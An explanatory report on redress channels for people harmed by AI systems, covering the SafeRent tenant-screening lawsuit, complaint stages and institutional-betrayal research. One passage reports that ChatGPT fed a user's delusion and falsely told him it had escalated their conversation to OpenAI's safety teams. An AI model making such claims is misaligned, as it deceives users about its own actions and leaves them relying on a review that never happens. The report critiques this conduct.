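# Designing redress channels for people harmed by AI systems

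## What a redress channel is and what it must do

Redress means setting right a harm that has already happened. A redress channel is a procedure through which a person can report a harm and obtain a decision, a correction or a remedy. The complainant is the person who reports the harm, whether they or someone else suffered it, and the respondent is the person or organisation they complain about. Hospitals, banks and universities have run such procedures for decades. Organisations that build or use AI systems need them too, because automated decisions can deprive people of a home or a benefit payment, and chatbots and image generators can injure people directly.

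In 2021 Mary Louis, a tenant in Malden, Massachusetts, applied for a flat in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. A public housing voucher covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan screened applicants with the SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that SafeRent Solutions computes from credit history, evictions and other records. The formula gave no weight to vouchers. Louis scored below Metropolitan's minimum and did not get the flat. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), whose lawyers represented her, described what happened next in an amended complaint. It is one side's account, though it cites emails by date and minute. SafeRent's marketing described the score as "rules-based", so some people would not call it AI, but the technique made no difference to Louis's difficulties.

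### The stages of a complaint

Every channel has the same stages: noticing the harm, finding the channel, filing, acknowledgement, assessment, decision, remedy and follow-up. People can notice a harm without knowing what caused it. Louis knew at once that she had lost the flat, and Metropolitan's email of 27 May 2021 named the score. But according to Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine, she understood only months later, when a legal aid lawyer explained it, that an algorithm had made the decision and that its criteria might have little to do with her record as a tenant.

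Louis had more trouble finding a channel. Metropolitan's email gave her the screening company's phone number in case the report contained a mistake. US law entitles rejected applicants to a copy of their screening report and lets them dispute errors in it. But Louis had no error to dispute, and had told the property manager herself that her credit was poor. She objected that old consumer debts were a bad guide to whether she would pay rent, which she had done on time for at least 16 years. She could use the only channel offered to correct data but not to have a judgement reconsidered, so she wrote to Metropolitan instead.

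She filed her appeal at 10:17 on 6 July, offering references from two landlords and from employers. At 10:21 Metropolitan replied that "we do not accept appeals" and that it could not override the screening. It had acknowledged and refused her appeal within four minutes, without assessing it. Other complainants receive only an acknowledgement. AlgorithmWatch's *Fighting in the Dark* describes a French engineer who found that recruiting software could share blocklists of applicants between employers. He spent years trying to alert the data protection authority and the equality body, and received only a confirmation of receipt.

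Louis went to court for the remaining stages, suing in May 2022 with another tenant, Monica Douglas, on behalf of voucher holders across the state. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* records that the judge let the discrimination claims proceed in July 2023, the parties settled, and the court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024, almost three and a half years after the refusal. No court ruled on whether the score discriminated, and SafeRent maintains that it was lawful. The company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which $1.1 million went on lawyers' fees and costs. Louis received a $10,000 award as a named plaintiff. By then she had probably paid about $8,000 in extra rent, since the flat she took instead cost $200 more a month. Follow-up, the stage at which somebody checks that the remedy happens, is unusually strong here because SafeRent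 must change how it screens voucher holders for at least five years, and the court can enforce that.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, distinguishes four kinds of remedy: "recourse" halts the harm, "repair" returns the person to their earlier position, "reparation" compensates them, and "prevention" stops the harm before it occurs. Louis got reparation for herself and prevention for later applicants, but she did not get the flat.

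Douglas did win an appeal with a different landlord, Corcoran, which had turned her down on a SafeRent Score that same summer. She first appealed alone, explaining that she had an old eviction because the landlord wanted the unit for a relative, and lost. Then a local advocacy group, City Life/Vida Urbana, helped her write a second appeal, and Corcoran accepted her, so a landlord could depart from the score. Her lawyers credit the group's advocacy, though we can't tell from one case whether the better document or the organisation's backing made the difference. Either way, she needed help that many people do not have. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because contesting an AI system often takes legal, technical and organisational resources beyond an individual's reach.

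### Four channels

Louis wanted an appeal. People harmed by AI systems can also report an incident or ask a website to take content down, and company staff who see a danger can blow the whistle. These channels differ in who may use them and what they can provide.

| Channel | Who files | Who decides | What the filer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Anyone who saw or learned of the harm | Database editors, or an authority that collects reports | A record, and perhaps a fix that protects others |
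| Takedown | The person shown in the content, or someone acting for them | The platform or site that hosts it | Removal |
| Appeal | The person the decision affects | The organisation that made the decision, or an outside reviewer | A new decision, sometimes with reasons |
| Whistleblowing | An employee or other insider | Company compliance staff, the board or a regulator | An inquiry, and protection from retaliation |

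Incident reporting is a borderline case of redress. The AI Incident Database's *Mary Louis* page lists her case with a short summary and the size of the settlement. That is useful to researchers and regulators, but Louis could have gained nothing by filing it. The table omits compensation because in practice it usually takes a lawsuit or a settlement. The EU's AI Act does not guarantee compensation either, as *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out, though it lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, demand an explanation of certain decisions and report violations with legal protection.

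### Where complaints about AI get stuck

In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) give the most systematic account of the obstacles. They split the search for redress into four steps and collect cases of people failing at each. The first step is starting the search. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public didn't learn of it until October 2018, from a university research paper. For those twenty months, nobody outside could have complained about it. Some harms are also impossible to see from one person's case. Hiring software at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only their own rejection.

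Next the person has to choose where to go. A company's own complaints desk costs least, but the company has little incentive to make it easy to find, and Pi and Proctor find it unclear whether desks for AI complaints exist or work. Some firms and charities deny the problem. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice president of the charity accused the user of lying, and later retracted the accusation. The person can also go to a regulator, a court or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles disputes without a trial). Courts are slow and expensive. Pi and Proctor's best example of an ombudsman at work comes from Finland, where police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify possible victims of child abuse. The data protection ombudsman ordered the police to inform the victims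 and called for the deletion of their data. But the police had reported the data breach themselves, so the case is little evidence of what happens when a victim has to start the process.

The third step is getting evidence. Teachers in Houston suspected that an algorithm had underrated them but could not check because the developer treated its workings as a trade secret. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose such evidence, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

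At the last step, the complainant receives a decision and must accept it or contest it. British exam boards withdrew grades assigned by an algorithm, but they could not undo students' distress or restore the opportunities lost in the meantime. Pi and Proctor found that organisations rarely offer psychological support to the people they have harmed. They also quote the scholar Sara Ahmed on formal complaints: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled." Handling a complaint badly can amount to what psychologists call institutional betrayal, which is harm an institution does to people who trust or depend on it by failing to prevent a wrong or by responding badly to it.

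Pi and Proctor chose these cases as illustrations. The cases show that each obstacle is real, but they can't be used to estimate how often it stops someone. People who never learned that an algorithm was involved leave no case to collect, so such a collection probably understates the earliest obstacle most.

Much of this also happens in disputes with insurers. AI mainly adds distance between the harmed person and whoever could fix the problem. The person may not even know that a system was involved. The Lever's *Rage Against the Algorithm* describes how Robert Austin, a Texan, kept applying for benefits he was eligible for while the state kept asking for the same forms. Legal aid lawyers eventually learned that an automated verification system, developed for Texas by the consulting firm Deloitte, was losing paperwork and issuing wrongful denials. Austin might never have learned of Deloitte's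 role by calling the helpline.

Several firms may also share responsibility. Metropolitan told Louis that it could not override the score. According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent argued in its defence that it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords. Each had a point, because SafeRent controlled the formula and the landlord set the minimum score. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* names two conditions for redress in such cases. The necessary parties must agree to a remedy, or someone must compel them, and the remedy must be possible given what each party controls. Louis's lawsuit met the first condition by compulsion.

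The harmed person may have no contract with any of these firms. SafeRent's customer was the landlord. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never have used the tool that made it or the site that shows it. She cannot threaten to take her business elsewhere. The companies may have no account or customer number for her, and no support queue that handles complaints like hers.

### Trust and trustworthiness

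Trust in a channel is what people believe about it, while trustworthiness is how well it performs. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a test of performance based on whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Metropolitan would have failed the first part of this test, but its refusal was clear, and Louis went to find a lawyer. A channel that only appears to work can do more damage because people may rely on it instead of seeking help elsewhere.

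In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to report their conversation to OpenAI. Over about three weeks, its replies had convinced him that he had made a dangerous mathematical discovery, and he was now coming out of the delusion. The *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), filed on his behalf, quotes replies saying that the system had marked the session as a high-severity incident and that OpenAI's safety teams would review it. Both claims were false, because ChatGPT had no means of triggering a human review. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now do this. It could not, and an ordinary user would have been even less able to tell that from the replies.

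Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support address, which was a real channel. According to Adler's analysis, excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), support sent some automated messages and then explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When Brooks protested that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for escalation to the safety or legal team, he got a general note about chatbot errors. His lawyers say a support agent eventually wrote that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". The admission came without a remedy, and Brooks is now suing in California. OpenAI told Nolan that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but that doesn't address his complaint about the support channel.

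Conversely, people may stay away from a channel that works. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a charity that sued alongside Louis, helps voucher holders who have 120 days to find a home before they must ask for an extension. Its staff said they could not regularly encourage clients to apply where landlords used SafeRent, because they feared the clients would be rejected outright. If one of those landlords began hearing appeals fairly, clients who had not applied would not find out. A channel's reputation lags behind its performance, and most people deal with a given channel once, if ever.

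Researchers can measure stated trust in a redress channel by surveying people, and revealed trust by observing whether people file a complaint after a harm, see it through, and return after another harm. Survey answers often come from people who have never used the channel they are rating. Filing a complaint doesn't always show trust either, because some people file when they have nowhere else to go. Most of the people AlgorithmWatch interviewed had first complained through official channels, in vain, so counting their filings as signs of trust would have been wrong. Few complaints may mean that little harm occurred or that nobody knew where to complain. Researchers can distinguish these only by estimating the reporting rate, which is the share of harms that reach the channel.

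Such figures are scarce for AI channels, which is one reason to look at American universities. Title IX, part of a 1972 law, bans sex discrimination in education and requires universities to deal with complaints of sexual misconduct. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Title IX Coordinator Roles and Responsibilities Guide to 2020 OCR Regulations* (2020) explains that, under federal regulations from that year, a coordinator at each institution receives reports, contacts the complainant about support and options, and oversees the grievance process without deciding its outcome. *Complainant and Respondent*, guidance from the State University of New York, notes that anyone may make a report, including someone who was not the victim. An investigation and hearing can begin only after the complainant files or the coordinator signs a formal complaint, a document that alleges sexual harassment and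 asks the university to investigate. The University of Colorado Boulder warns that a document without those elements does not qualify, even if it is titled "Formal Complaint". Because many universities run similar procedures with the same formal threshold, researchers can compare how many reports become formal complaints and trace attrition, the loss of cases between stages. The comparison with AI is limited because a university usually knows both parties and has continuing obligations to them, while an AI company may never have heard of the person its product harmed. University records are therefore more useful for identifying where a complaint procedure loses people than for estimating how many an AI channel would lose.

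## How an institution's response can add to the harm

A bad complaint procedure may cause new harm on top of the harm a person came to complain about. The psychological explanation for this institutional betrayal comes from research on abuse by people close to the victim.

### From families to institutions

Many accounts of trauma attribute symptoms to fear, such as the terror of a battle or an earthquake. In the 1990s the American psychologist Jennifer Freyd proposed that betrayal does damage too. Under her betrayal trauma theory, abuse by someone the victim trusts or needs is more harmful than abuse by a stranger. People normally pull away from someone they realise is mistreating them, but a child can't pull away from a parent who provides food and shelter, so the child may be safer not noticing the abuse, or forgetting it. This "betrayal blindness", as Freyd calls it, preserves the relationship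 but leaves the child exposed to more abuse. The distress comes out later as anxiety, physical complaints or dissociation, a sense of being cut off from one's own thoughts and surroundings. Other psychologists have disputed the claim about forgetting, though the survey findings on institutions don't depend on it.

*Institutional Betrayal* (Smith and Freyd, 2014) applied the theory to universities, churches, armies and other institutions. Its main example is Lizzy Seeberg, a 19-year-old student at Saint Mary's College. She told the campus police at the neighbouring University of Notre Dame that one of its football players had sexually assaulted her. Other players sent her text messages, including a warning that "messing with Notre Dame football is a bad idea". The police interviewed her repeatedly but took two weeks to interview the player. By then she had died by suicide, ten days after making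 the report. The university's president declined to speak to her parents, and the university refused to give them the records of her complaint. A disciplinary hearing later found the player not responsible.

An institution can fail to prevent a harm or respond badly to it either through an act, such as refusing the Seebergs the records, or through an omission, such as not interviewing the player for two weeks. Omissions are harder to recognise because the person harmed has to know what should have happened. It's also hard to tell from a single case whether the institution treats everyone this way.

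Seeberg did not study at Notre Dame, but she had grown up admiring it in a family of alumni and football fans, and its police were in charge of her complaint. The definition covers her because it requires only that a person trust or depend on the institution. Smith and Freyd also describe people who depend on an institution without trusting it, such as a woman who does not expect the legal system to take domestic violence seriously but needs it to get a divorce.

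### What the questionnaire counts

Smith and Freyd wrote the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) to measure institutional betrayal. Participants answer questions about a harmful event, usually an unwanted sexual experience. They then answer yes or no to each of seven possible failings, which follow the words "did an institution play a role by". Each yes scores one point, so totals run from 0 to 7. Further questions record what kind of institution it was and whether the person still belongs to it. A later version lists twelve failings, including denying that the event happened and making it difficult to remain a member.

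The Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) score counts the kinds of failing but doesn't measure how bad each one was. A woman whose university covered up a rape and a woman whose hall of residence treated groping as a joke could both score 1. Smith and Freyd compare the IBQ to a census or checklist, and they don't expect the failings to occur together.

They also chose to ask what the institution did instead of how betrayed the person felt, since people may not see an institution's conduct as a betrayal. The answers still involve judgement, because two people who got the same email could disagree about whether it counts as "responding inadequately." Researchers have since built a separate instrument for measuring whether people expect betrayal. *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* treats the fear as an attitude that anyone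 in a community can hold, whether or not anything has happened to them.

### The first study

Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, first used the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) with 345 women at a large public university in the northwestern United States. The women had signed up for course credit without knowing the topic, so they weren't drawn to the study by a grievance. Among them, 233 (68%) had had at least one unwanted sexual experience, and 46% of those women reported at least one form of institutional betrayal. The institution they had in mind was most often a university or part of one.

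| What the institution did | Share of the 233 women | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Made such experiences seem common or like no big deal | 21.5% | 50 |
| Made the experience seem more likely to occur | 16.7% | 39 |
| Took no proactive steps to prevent it | 10.7% | 25 |
| Made it difficult to report | 9.0% | 21 |
| Covered it up | 8.6% | 20 |
| Responded inadequately, if the woman reported it | 3.9% | 9 |
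| Punished her in some way | 2.1% | 5 |

The most common complaints were about the environment before the assault. The low figures for inadequate responses are hard to interpret because the percentages cover all 233 women, including any who never told the university and so gave it no report to respond to. Smith and Freyd don't say how many did report, so the nine women with an inadequate response could be a small fraction of those who reported or nearly all of them. Designers of redress channels can therefore learn much more from the study about campus culture than about complaint handling.

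Writers often cite the study as proof that betrayal worsens trauma. The finding is narrower. Smith and Freyd looked at six groups of symptoms: anxiety, depression, dissociation, sexual problems, sleep disturbance and a set typical of sexual abuse. For each they fitted an equation of this form:

symptoms = a + b₁ × assault + b₂ × betrayal + b₃ × (assault × betrayal)

Here "assault" is a woman's score for unwanted sexual experiences and "betrayal" is her IBQ score. The coefficient b₂, betrayal's own contribution, was not significant for any of the six. The important coefficient was b₃, the interaction. When it is positive, each extra point of assault goes with a larger rise in symptoms among women who report more betrayal. On this evidence, betrayal amplifies the effect of an assault but has no separate effect.

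Smith and Freyd report significant interactions for anxiety, dissociation, sexual problems and abuse-related symptoms, but none for depression or sleep. However, their table of coefficients marks only anxiety and abuse-related symptoms as significant. The coefficients for dissociation and sexual problems are less than twice their standard errors, so the table seems more reliable.

The R² values in this study's abstract, .10 to .17, are the shares of the differences in symptoms between women that the whole equation accounts for, including assault. The abstract lists them beside the statement that women who reported betrayal had more symptoms, so a reader could easily mistake them for the size of betrayal's effect. In the strongest case, with an R² of .17, assault alone accounts for about .14 (the square of its .38 correlation with those symptoms). That leaves two or three percentage points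 for betrayal and the interaction together.

### Stronger links, same doubt about causes

Adams-Clark and Freyd (2026), in *Contextual Factors Associated with Posttraumatic Stress Among Campus Sexual Assault Survivors*, found a clearer association between institutional betrayal and post-traumatic stress. They surveyed students at a large public university in the Pacific Northwest and analysed responses from 245 sexual assault survivors who had told a friend or relative. Scores on the twelve-item Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) correlated with post-traumatic stress at r = .35, so betrayal taken alone would account for about 12% of the variation in symptoms.

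Much of that 12% overlaps with other problems that follow an assault, so Adams-Clark and Freyd added their predictors in steps. They began with assault history, demographic details, self-blame and avoidance coping (handling distress through distraction or drinking, for example), which together explained 39.6% of the differences in symptoms. The survivor's relationship with the perpetrator, her social support and the reactions of friends and family explained another 8.7 percentage points. Institutional betrayal, added last, explained a further 2.4. Each additional kind of betrayal was associated with about 1.7 more points on a symptom scale that runs to 80, where 33 is a usual clinical cutoff. Avoidance coping was the strongest single predictor.

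The 2.4-point figure could understate or overstate the effect, depending on what causes what. A student whose university brushes her off may start to blame herself, or to avoid everything that reminds her of the assault. Some of the harm from betrayal would then be counted under self-blame or avoidance, and 2.4 would be too low. But Adams-Clark and Freyd acknowledge that more distressed people may be more likely to experience betrayal. Distress could also colour their memory of how the university behaved. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered all the questions at a single point in time, so it can't establish which came first.

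*When Institutions Harm Those Who Depend on Them* (Christl, Pham and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 empirical studies of institutional betrayal, most of them in military, university or healthcare settings. According to *When Institutions Betray* (2024), the team's summary for general readers, 15 of the studies looked at mental health and consistently found that people who had suffered both a trauma and a betrayal were more distressed than people who had suffered the trauma alone. This supports an association but is much weaker evidence that the betrayal caused the added distress, and the reviewers call for longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. Freyd co-wrote much of the central work and belongs to the Center for Institutional Courage, so tests by other groups would be useful.

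*The lingering wounds of betrayal* (Levi-Belz, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test in a very different setting, the aftermath of the 7 October terrorist attack in Israel. The researchers surveyed a nationwide group of Israeli adults in August 2023, two months before the attack, then a month after it and again a year later. In total, 600 people completed all three rounds. Those who reported betrayal by trusted authorities or institutions in the second round had more anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and burnout in the third. This held after the researchers accounted for symptoms before the attack, direct exposure to it and the loss of a loved one.

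So prior distress alone probably doesn't explain the link, but distress that began with the attack might. The listed controls don't include symptoms in the month after the attack, when participants answered the questions on betrayal, and the most distressed may have judged the authorities most harshly. The size of the effect is unclear because the abstract gives a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size) of .054, but the F statistic printed next to it implies about .28. Levi-Belz and colleagues also measured betrayal as a moral injury, the lasting distress of seeing someone violate what is right, rather than with the IBQ, and their participants weren't necessarily complaining to anyone.

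Together, these studies make it likely that a bad response adds to the original harm, but they don't establish how much. Although researchers can't assign survivors to receive a bad response, they could persuade several universities to introduce a better procedure at different times and compare survivors' health before and after each change. Smith and Freyd suggested a similar approach in 2014, using repeated surveys around a policy change.

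### Institutional courage

Institutional courage is Freyd's term for the opposite of institutional betrayal. An institution shows it by being accountable, open and supportive towards people who report harm, even when doing so harms the institution. Examples include apologising for past wrongdoing, protecting whistleblowers and publishing an honest study of its own record.

Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023), in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*, were the first to try to measure institutional courage. They surveyed 805 full-time employees in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analyzed responses from the 317 who reported sexual harassment at work in the past year. These employees completed the 12-item Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) and a new 18-item Institutional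 Courage Questionnaire, both scored at one point for each yes. About 55% reported at least one form of betrayal, and 76% reported at least one form of courage.

The 76% figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because an employer can earn a point merely by "not covering up the experience". Both of the sample items that Smidt and colleagues quote are reversed IBQ items, so one would expect people who reported much betrayal to report little courage. Yet the two scores were almost unrelated (r = −.08). Perhaps many workplaces show both, with a helpful manager and a hostile personnel department. Or some participants may have answered carelessly, a known risk with paid online surveys, although Smidt and colleagues did screen for inattention and bots.

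The main result is that courage weakened the link between betrayal and how people felt about their jobs. Job satisfaction averaged about 16 points on the scale used. Based on the reported coefficients, each additional kind of betrayal was associated with satisfaction roughly 1.1 points lower where courage was low (one standard deviation below average) and 0.6 points lower where it was high. Commitment to the organisation followed the same pattern. These interactions are small, each adding about two percentage points to the variance explained, and betrayal was still associated with lower satisfaction even where courage was high.

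The health findings are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Betrayal predicted depression and anxiety, but courage did not predict either and did not weaken betrayal's link with them. For physical symptoms such as aches and fatigue, courage was associated with fewer symptoms where betrayal was very low and more symptoms where it was very high. Smidt and colleagues suggest that good conduct may look insincere after serious betrayal, or that a few extreme cases produced the result. Adams-Clark and Freyd cite later work with undergraduate survivors, by Adams-Clark and colleagues in 2024, in which courage weakened the link between betrayal and trauma symptoms, so it remains unclear whether courage protects health.

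Smidt and colleagues found no correlation (.00) in their sample between employees' experience of betrayal and their trust in management. This is awkward if betrayal is a breach of trust, because employees who had experienced more of it should then trust their managers less. Smidt and colleagues say the result departs from their other findings and from a study of patients' trust in healthcare. Courage correlated with trust only weakly, at .14.

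This result has at least two possible explanations. Employees may separate the managers they deal with from the organisation that mishandled their complaint, or the trust scale may not have worked here. Trust correlated at only .12 with job satisfaction and .15 with commitment, while those two correlated with each other at .72. It would be odd for job satisfaction to have so little to do with trust in management, so a measurement problem seems more likely. Either way, the study doesn't support the assumption that people betrayed by an institution will say they distrust it. A company that relied on a trust survey to check whether its complaint procedure was hurting people could miss the harm.

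### Does the theory carry over to AI?

Nobody seems to have given the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) to people harmed by AI systems, so the case for applying its findings to them depends on how closely their position resembles that of students and employees. That resemblance varies a good deal from person to person.

An employee who raises a concern inside an AI company is in a similar position to the people Smidt and colleagues surveyed. The company pays their salary and, in the United States, often provides their health insurance. They chose to join, and leaving in the middle of a dispute would be costly. The main difference is that the complaint may be about a danger to the public instead of an injury to the employee. Researchers have already applied the concept of institutional betrayal outside sexual violence. Adams-Clark and Freyd (2021) applied it to universities' handling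 of the pandemic in *COVID-19-related institutional betrayal associated with trauma symptoms among undergraduate students*. The theory should therefore need little change to apply to company staff.

A person who relies on a chatbot is a less certain case, though many users certainly depend on these products. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes people turning to AI companions to relieve loneliness or cope with mental health problems, and puts the users of one such app, Replika, at over 10 million. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap has acknowledged that people rely on these systems for "pretty critical parts of their life", as Coda Story reported. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a more muted tone, users protested so strongly that the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business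 and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*.

All this is evidence of attachment to a product, but institutional betrayal requires trust in, or dependence on, the institution behind it. A user may feel close to a chatbot while hardly thinking about the company. Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter whose delusion ChatGPT had fed, believed the chatbot's false assurances that it had reported their conversation. That does not show that he trusted OpenAI before he wrote to its support address, but by then he depended on the company, since only OpenAI could examine what had gone wrong and change the system. His case fits both forms of betrayal reasonably well, because the product lacked adequate safeguards and the support desk then did not deal with his complaint.

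Users can also leave more easily than a student can change university, which ought to limit the harm. But if betrayal blindness works for chatbots as Freyd thinks it does in families, the users who depend on chatbots most will be the slowest to see that something is wrong. That is a guess from the theory, and no study described here tests it.

The hardest case is a person depicted in a sexual deepfake who has no relationship with the company hosting it. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021), an analysis of platforms' reporting procedures, notes that she may not even use the site. Betrayal blindness doesn't apply because she has no relationship to protect, and she may have had no trust to lose. But she depends on the company from the moment the harm begins, because the image is on its servers and she needs the company to remove it.

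Some research supports extending the concept this far. *A double betrayal* (2026) reports an online survey of 117 Israeli women who had survived violence by a partner. The abuse had happened outside the institutions that later dealt with it, but betrayal by those institutions still predicted all four groups of trauma symptoms, after accounting for the severity of the violence and other factors. In *Applying an Institutional Betrayal Lens to Caregiver Perceptions of Child Maltreatment Investigations*, Rosenthal, Christl and colleagues apply the argument from dependence to parents and other carers, who must rely on a child protection agency to keep their child safe.

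An older idea, "secondary victimisation", may better suit people with no earlier bond to the institution. Researchers on sexual assault use the term for the harm that police, hospitals and courts do to victims who come to them for help. In a study by the psychologist Rebecca Campbell that Smith and Freyd describe, women whom emergency-room staff treated badly after an assault were more distressed, sought less follow-up care and were less likely to receive emergency contraception than women whom staff treated with respect. A deepfake victim filling in a takedown form is more like these patients than like a student at a university she has long been attached to.

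The closest direct evidence comes from online platforms. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States about reporting nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images, real or AI-generated, shared without the consent of the person shown. The cases recounted in detail mostly involve real photographs. The researchers adapted the twelve IBQ items to platforms and found examples of nearly all of them in the interviews, above all difficulty in reporting and inadequate responses. They also found an example of punishment. One woman reported a man on Discord who had offered to pay her for sexual images while she was a minor, and moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". When she later reported to Reddit, she held back parts of the story for fear of another ban.

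Some participants had trusted the platforms a lot at first. The same woman had expected Reddit to keep her safe and even to work with the authorities on the legal side. Another participant expected almost nothing, having already seen how Facebook handled reports of phishing and how Instagram handled racist comments. All 13 reported anyway, because they saw few other ways of getting relief. Li and colleagues conclude that dependence is the central precondition. They also point out that platforms are worse than universities in one way, because a student can get away from a campus by transferring, but the images stay up even if a person deletes her account.

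This is good evidence that people can experience a platform's response as a further injury. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, a report on the harassment of writers and journalists, reaches a similar view of reporting tools without using the theory. Li and colleagues also write that part of the psychological toll can be traced directly to platforms, but they have less support for this claim because their participants did not fill in the IBQ and nobody measured their symptoms. Researchers who sort interviews by a list of betrayals are also bound to find some. Li and colleagues recruited partly through an advocacy organisation and looked for people with long experience of reporting, so their sample probably leans towards the worst cases.

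The university studies don't separate the effect of broken trust from the effect of dependence alone. Studying deepfake victims could help separate the two, because all of them need the site hosting the image to act, but some have an account there and others have never visited it. If broken trust causes the harm, account holders should be more distressed when the site refuses to remove the image, particularly those who had thought well of the company. If dependence is enough, victims who have never visited the site should be just as distressed.

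## Why most people who are harmed do not complain

A redress channel can't help people who never use it, so it must first get them to report. On American campuses, students who experience sexual misconduct rarely do. Adams-Clark, Harsey and Freyd (2024), in *Factors of Institutional Betrayal Associated with PTSD Symptoms*, surveyed undergraduates at a large public university in the Pacific Northwest and identified 178 who had experienced sexual contact without consent by another student. Seven (3.9%) had reported it to the Title IX office, one had gone to the police, three to the counselling centre and none to the health centre.

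Only seven people had reported, so the true rate on that campus could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 8%. But Adams-Clark and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. McGraw and Tyler (2022) found that 1.6% of 317 campus survivors had gone to the Title IX office. Demers and colleagues (2018) found higher rates, 7% after unwanted sexual contact and 12% after unwanted intercourse, but they counted anyone who had told campus authorities or a campus support service. These rates are for sexual assault and can't be used to estimate how often people report AI harms. A tenant rejected by an algorithm is less likely than a rape survivor to stay silent out of shame, but the tenant may not know there is anything to report.

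### What holds people back

In 2021 the psychologist Kathryn Holland and colleagues sorted survivors' reasons for not using campus services into three groups. Adams-Clark and colleagues gave the resulting questionnaire to the 171 students who had not reported, and the students rated each possible reason from 0 ("No") to 3 ("Yes, definitely").

| Barrier | Typical reasons | Average rating per reason |
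|---|---|---|
| Socioemotional | Shame, self-blame, fear of retaliation or of losing friends | 1.1 |
| Minimisation | The incident did not seem serious enough | 1.7 |
| Fear of negative treatment | Staff would be judgmental, hostile or no help | 1.0 |

Minimisation scored highest, even though 64 of the 178 students had experienced a completed rape while at college. Designers therefore can't reach people who think their injuries don't count just by making a form easier to fill in, because those people won't look for one.

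The researchers also tested whether the university's conduct was associated with higher barriers. They split the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) into two scores. "Institutional Climate" counts three failings that precede an assault, such as making these experiences seem normal. "Institutional Response" counts six failings that follow it, such as denying the experience or making it difficult to report. They dropped three other items about the handling of official reports because these students had not made any. The response score therefore measures things like a dismissive remark from a member of staff, not how well the Title IX office handles a case.

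When the researchers put both scores into one regression, along with each student's history of assault, climate predicted fear of negative treatment (b = 1.52, t = 2.57) and response did not (b = 0.70, t = 1.01). One sentence in the paper's results section lists response as the predictor, but the table of coefficients and the abstract both list climate. The effect is modest. The regression used the square root of the scores, so a student who reported all three climate failings would score about 2.6 points higher on the 15-point fear scale than one who reported none.

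Taken one at a time, the climate and response scores correlated with fear almost equally (.30 and .27), and their regression coefficients are too imprecise to rank with confidence. The results therefore don't establish that climate matters much more than response. The regression suggests that climate matters even among students with the same response score. But the survey was cross-sectional, so students who already expected bad treatment may have judged the campus more harshly.

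The results for the other two barriers were different. Neither score predicted socioemotional barriers once the researchers accounted for assault history. Students who reported more bad responses minimised their assault less. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that students who take an assault seriously talk to more people at the university about it and so get more bad responses.

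A well-designed form will probably do little on its own in an institution that people distrust. A student who has watched her university dismiss assaults has evidence about how it would treat hers, and a clearer form doesn't change that evidence. Adams-Clark and colleagues warn that universities could reform their procedures and still see few students come forward. They cite a study by Griffin and colleagues (2022) in which one student explained her silence by saying, "I saw what my best friend went through when she reported." The IBQ doesn't record such second-hand experience, so the study by Adams-Clark and colleagues may understate how much an institution's past conduct deters people.

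They advise the university to make its reforms visible by publishing what it has done, who is accountable and current data on sexual violence. Something similar should apply to AI companies and platforms, though that is an inference from one campus. A redesigned reporting page gives people little reason to expect better if they have seen the site leave fake sexual images up for weeks.

### Losing control of the report

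At most American universities, a student can't count on being able to tell a professor about a sexual assault without starting an investigation. Holland, Cortina and Freyd examined the policies of 150 colleges and universities for a 2018 article. According to the University of Oregon's *Study challenges reasoning behind sexual assault policies*, 97% required certain employees to report any sexual assault that a student disclosed, and the vast majority of the policies covered all or nearly all staff. Holland, Cortina and Freyd call this compelled disclosure because the employee must report the assault whether or not the survivor agrees.

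Universities largely chose to make mandatory reporting this broad. *A mixed method examination of support* (Holland, Howard Valdivia and Driessen, 2025) explains that federal guidance has long told universities to designate some employees as mandatory reporters but did not require them to include almost everyone. A 2024 federal rule would effectively have required that, but a judge struck it down nationwide.

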